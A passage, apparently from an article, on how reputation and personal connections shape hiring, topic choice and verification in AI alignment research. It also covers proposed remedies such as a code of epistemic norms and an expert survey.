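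Knowing people also helps in getting hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This is quicker, but it favors people who have spent time around established researchers, as Valentine did at his party. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers discuss their work, also requires the trust of existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough.

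Influence can also run from students to supervisors. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing academics towards mechanistic interpretability. They joked that students needed advisers, funders needed grantees, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Both explanations could be right if prominent people attracted the students, who then attracted the professors. In that case, some professors took up the subject without deferring to anyone.

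### Proposals to rely less on reputation

People in effective altruism had proposed remedies before. *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions* suggested peer review within the community and collaborations between people who disagree. These would give Seyton an accepted way to criticise a colleague.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification of important claims. The code draws on Robert Merton's ideal that scientists should judge a claim by its method rather than the authority of whoever made it. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result.

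Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie was also the only person to code them. The measure probably misses much of the checking, because other researchers usually test a result after the original paper is published, as they did with sparse autoencoders.

Verification would make it easier to believe an unknown researcher and harder to believe a famous one without evidence. It would do less to change which problems people choose, since they could check their results carefully and still work on whatever is fashionable. *Expert Survey* addresses that choice more directly. It asked researchers in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 areas for importance and tractability, so that newcomers and funders could consult many opinions instead of those of a few famous people. But if the researchers surveyed took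 their opinions from the same few people, the ranking would repeat those opinions with the added authority of a survey.

Navaie also expects the first to adopt the code to be at a disadvantage. A team that waits six months for outside verification may lose credit to one that posts its result at once. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, already thinks that three months, the turnaround at the fastest conferences, is too long. Journals, funders or laboratories could reduce the disadvantage by requiring the same checks of everyone, including the best-known researchers.
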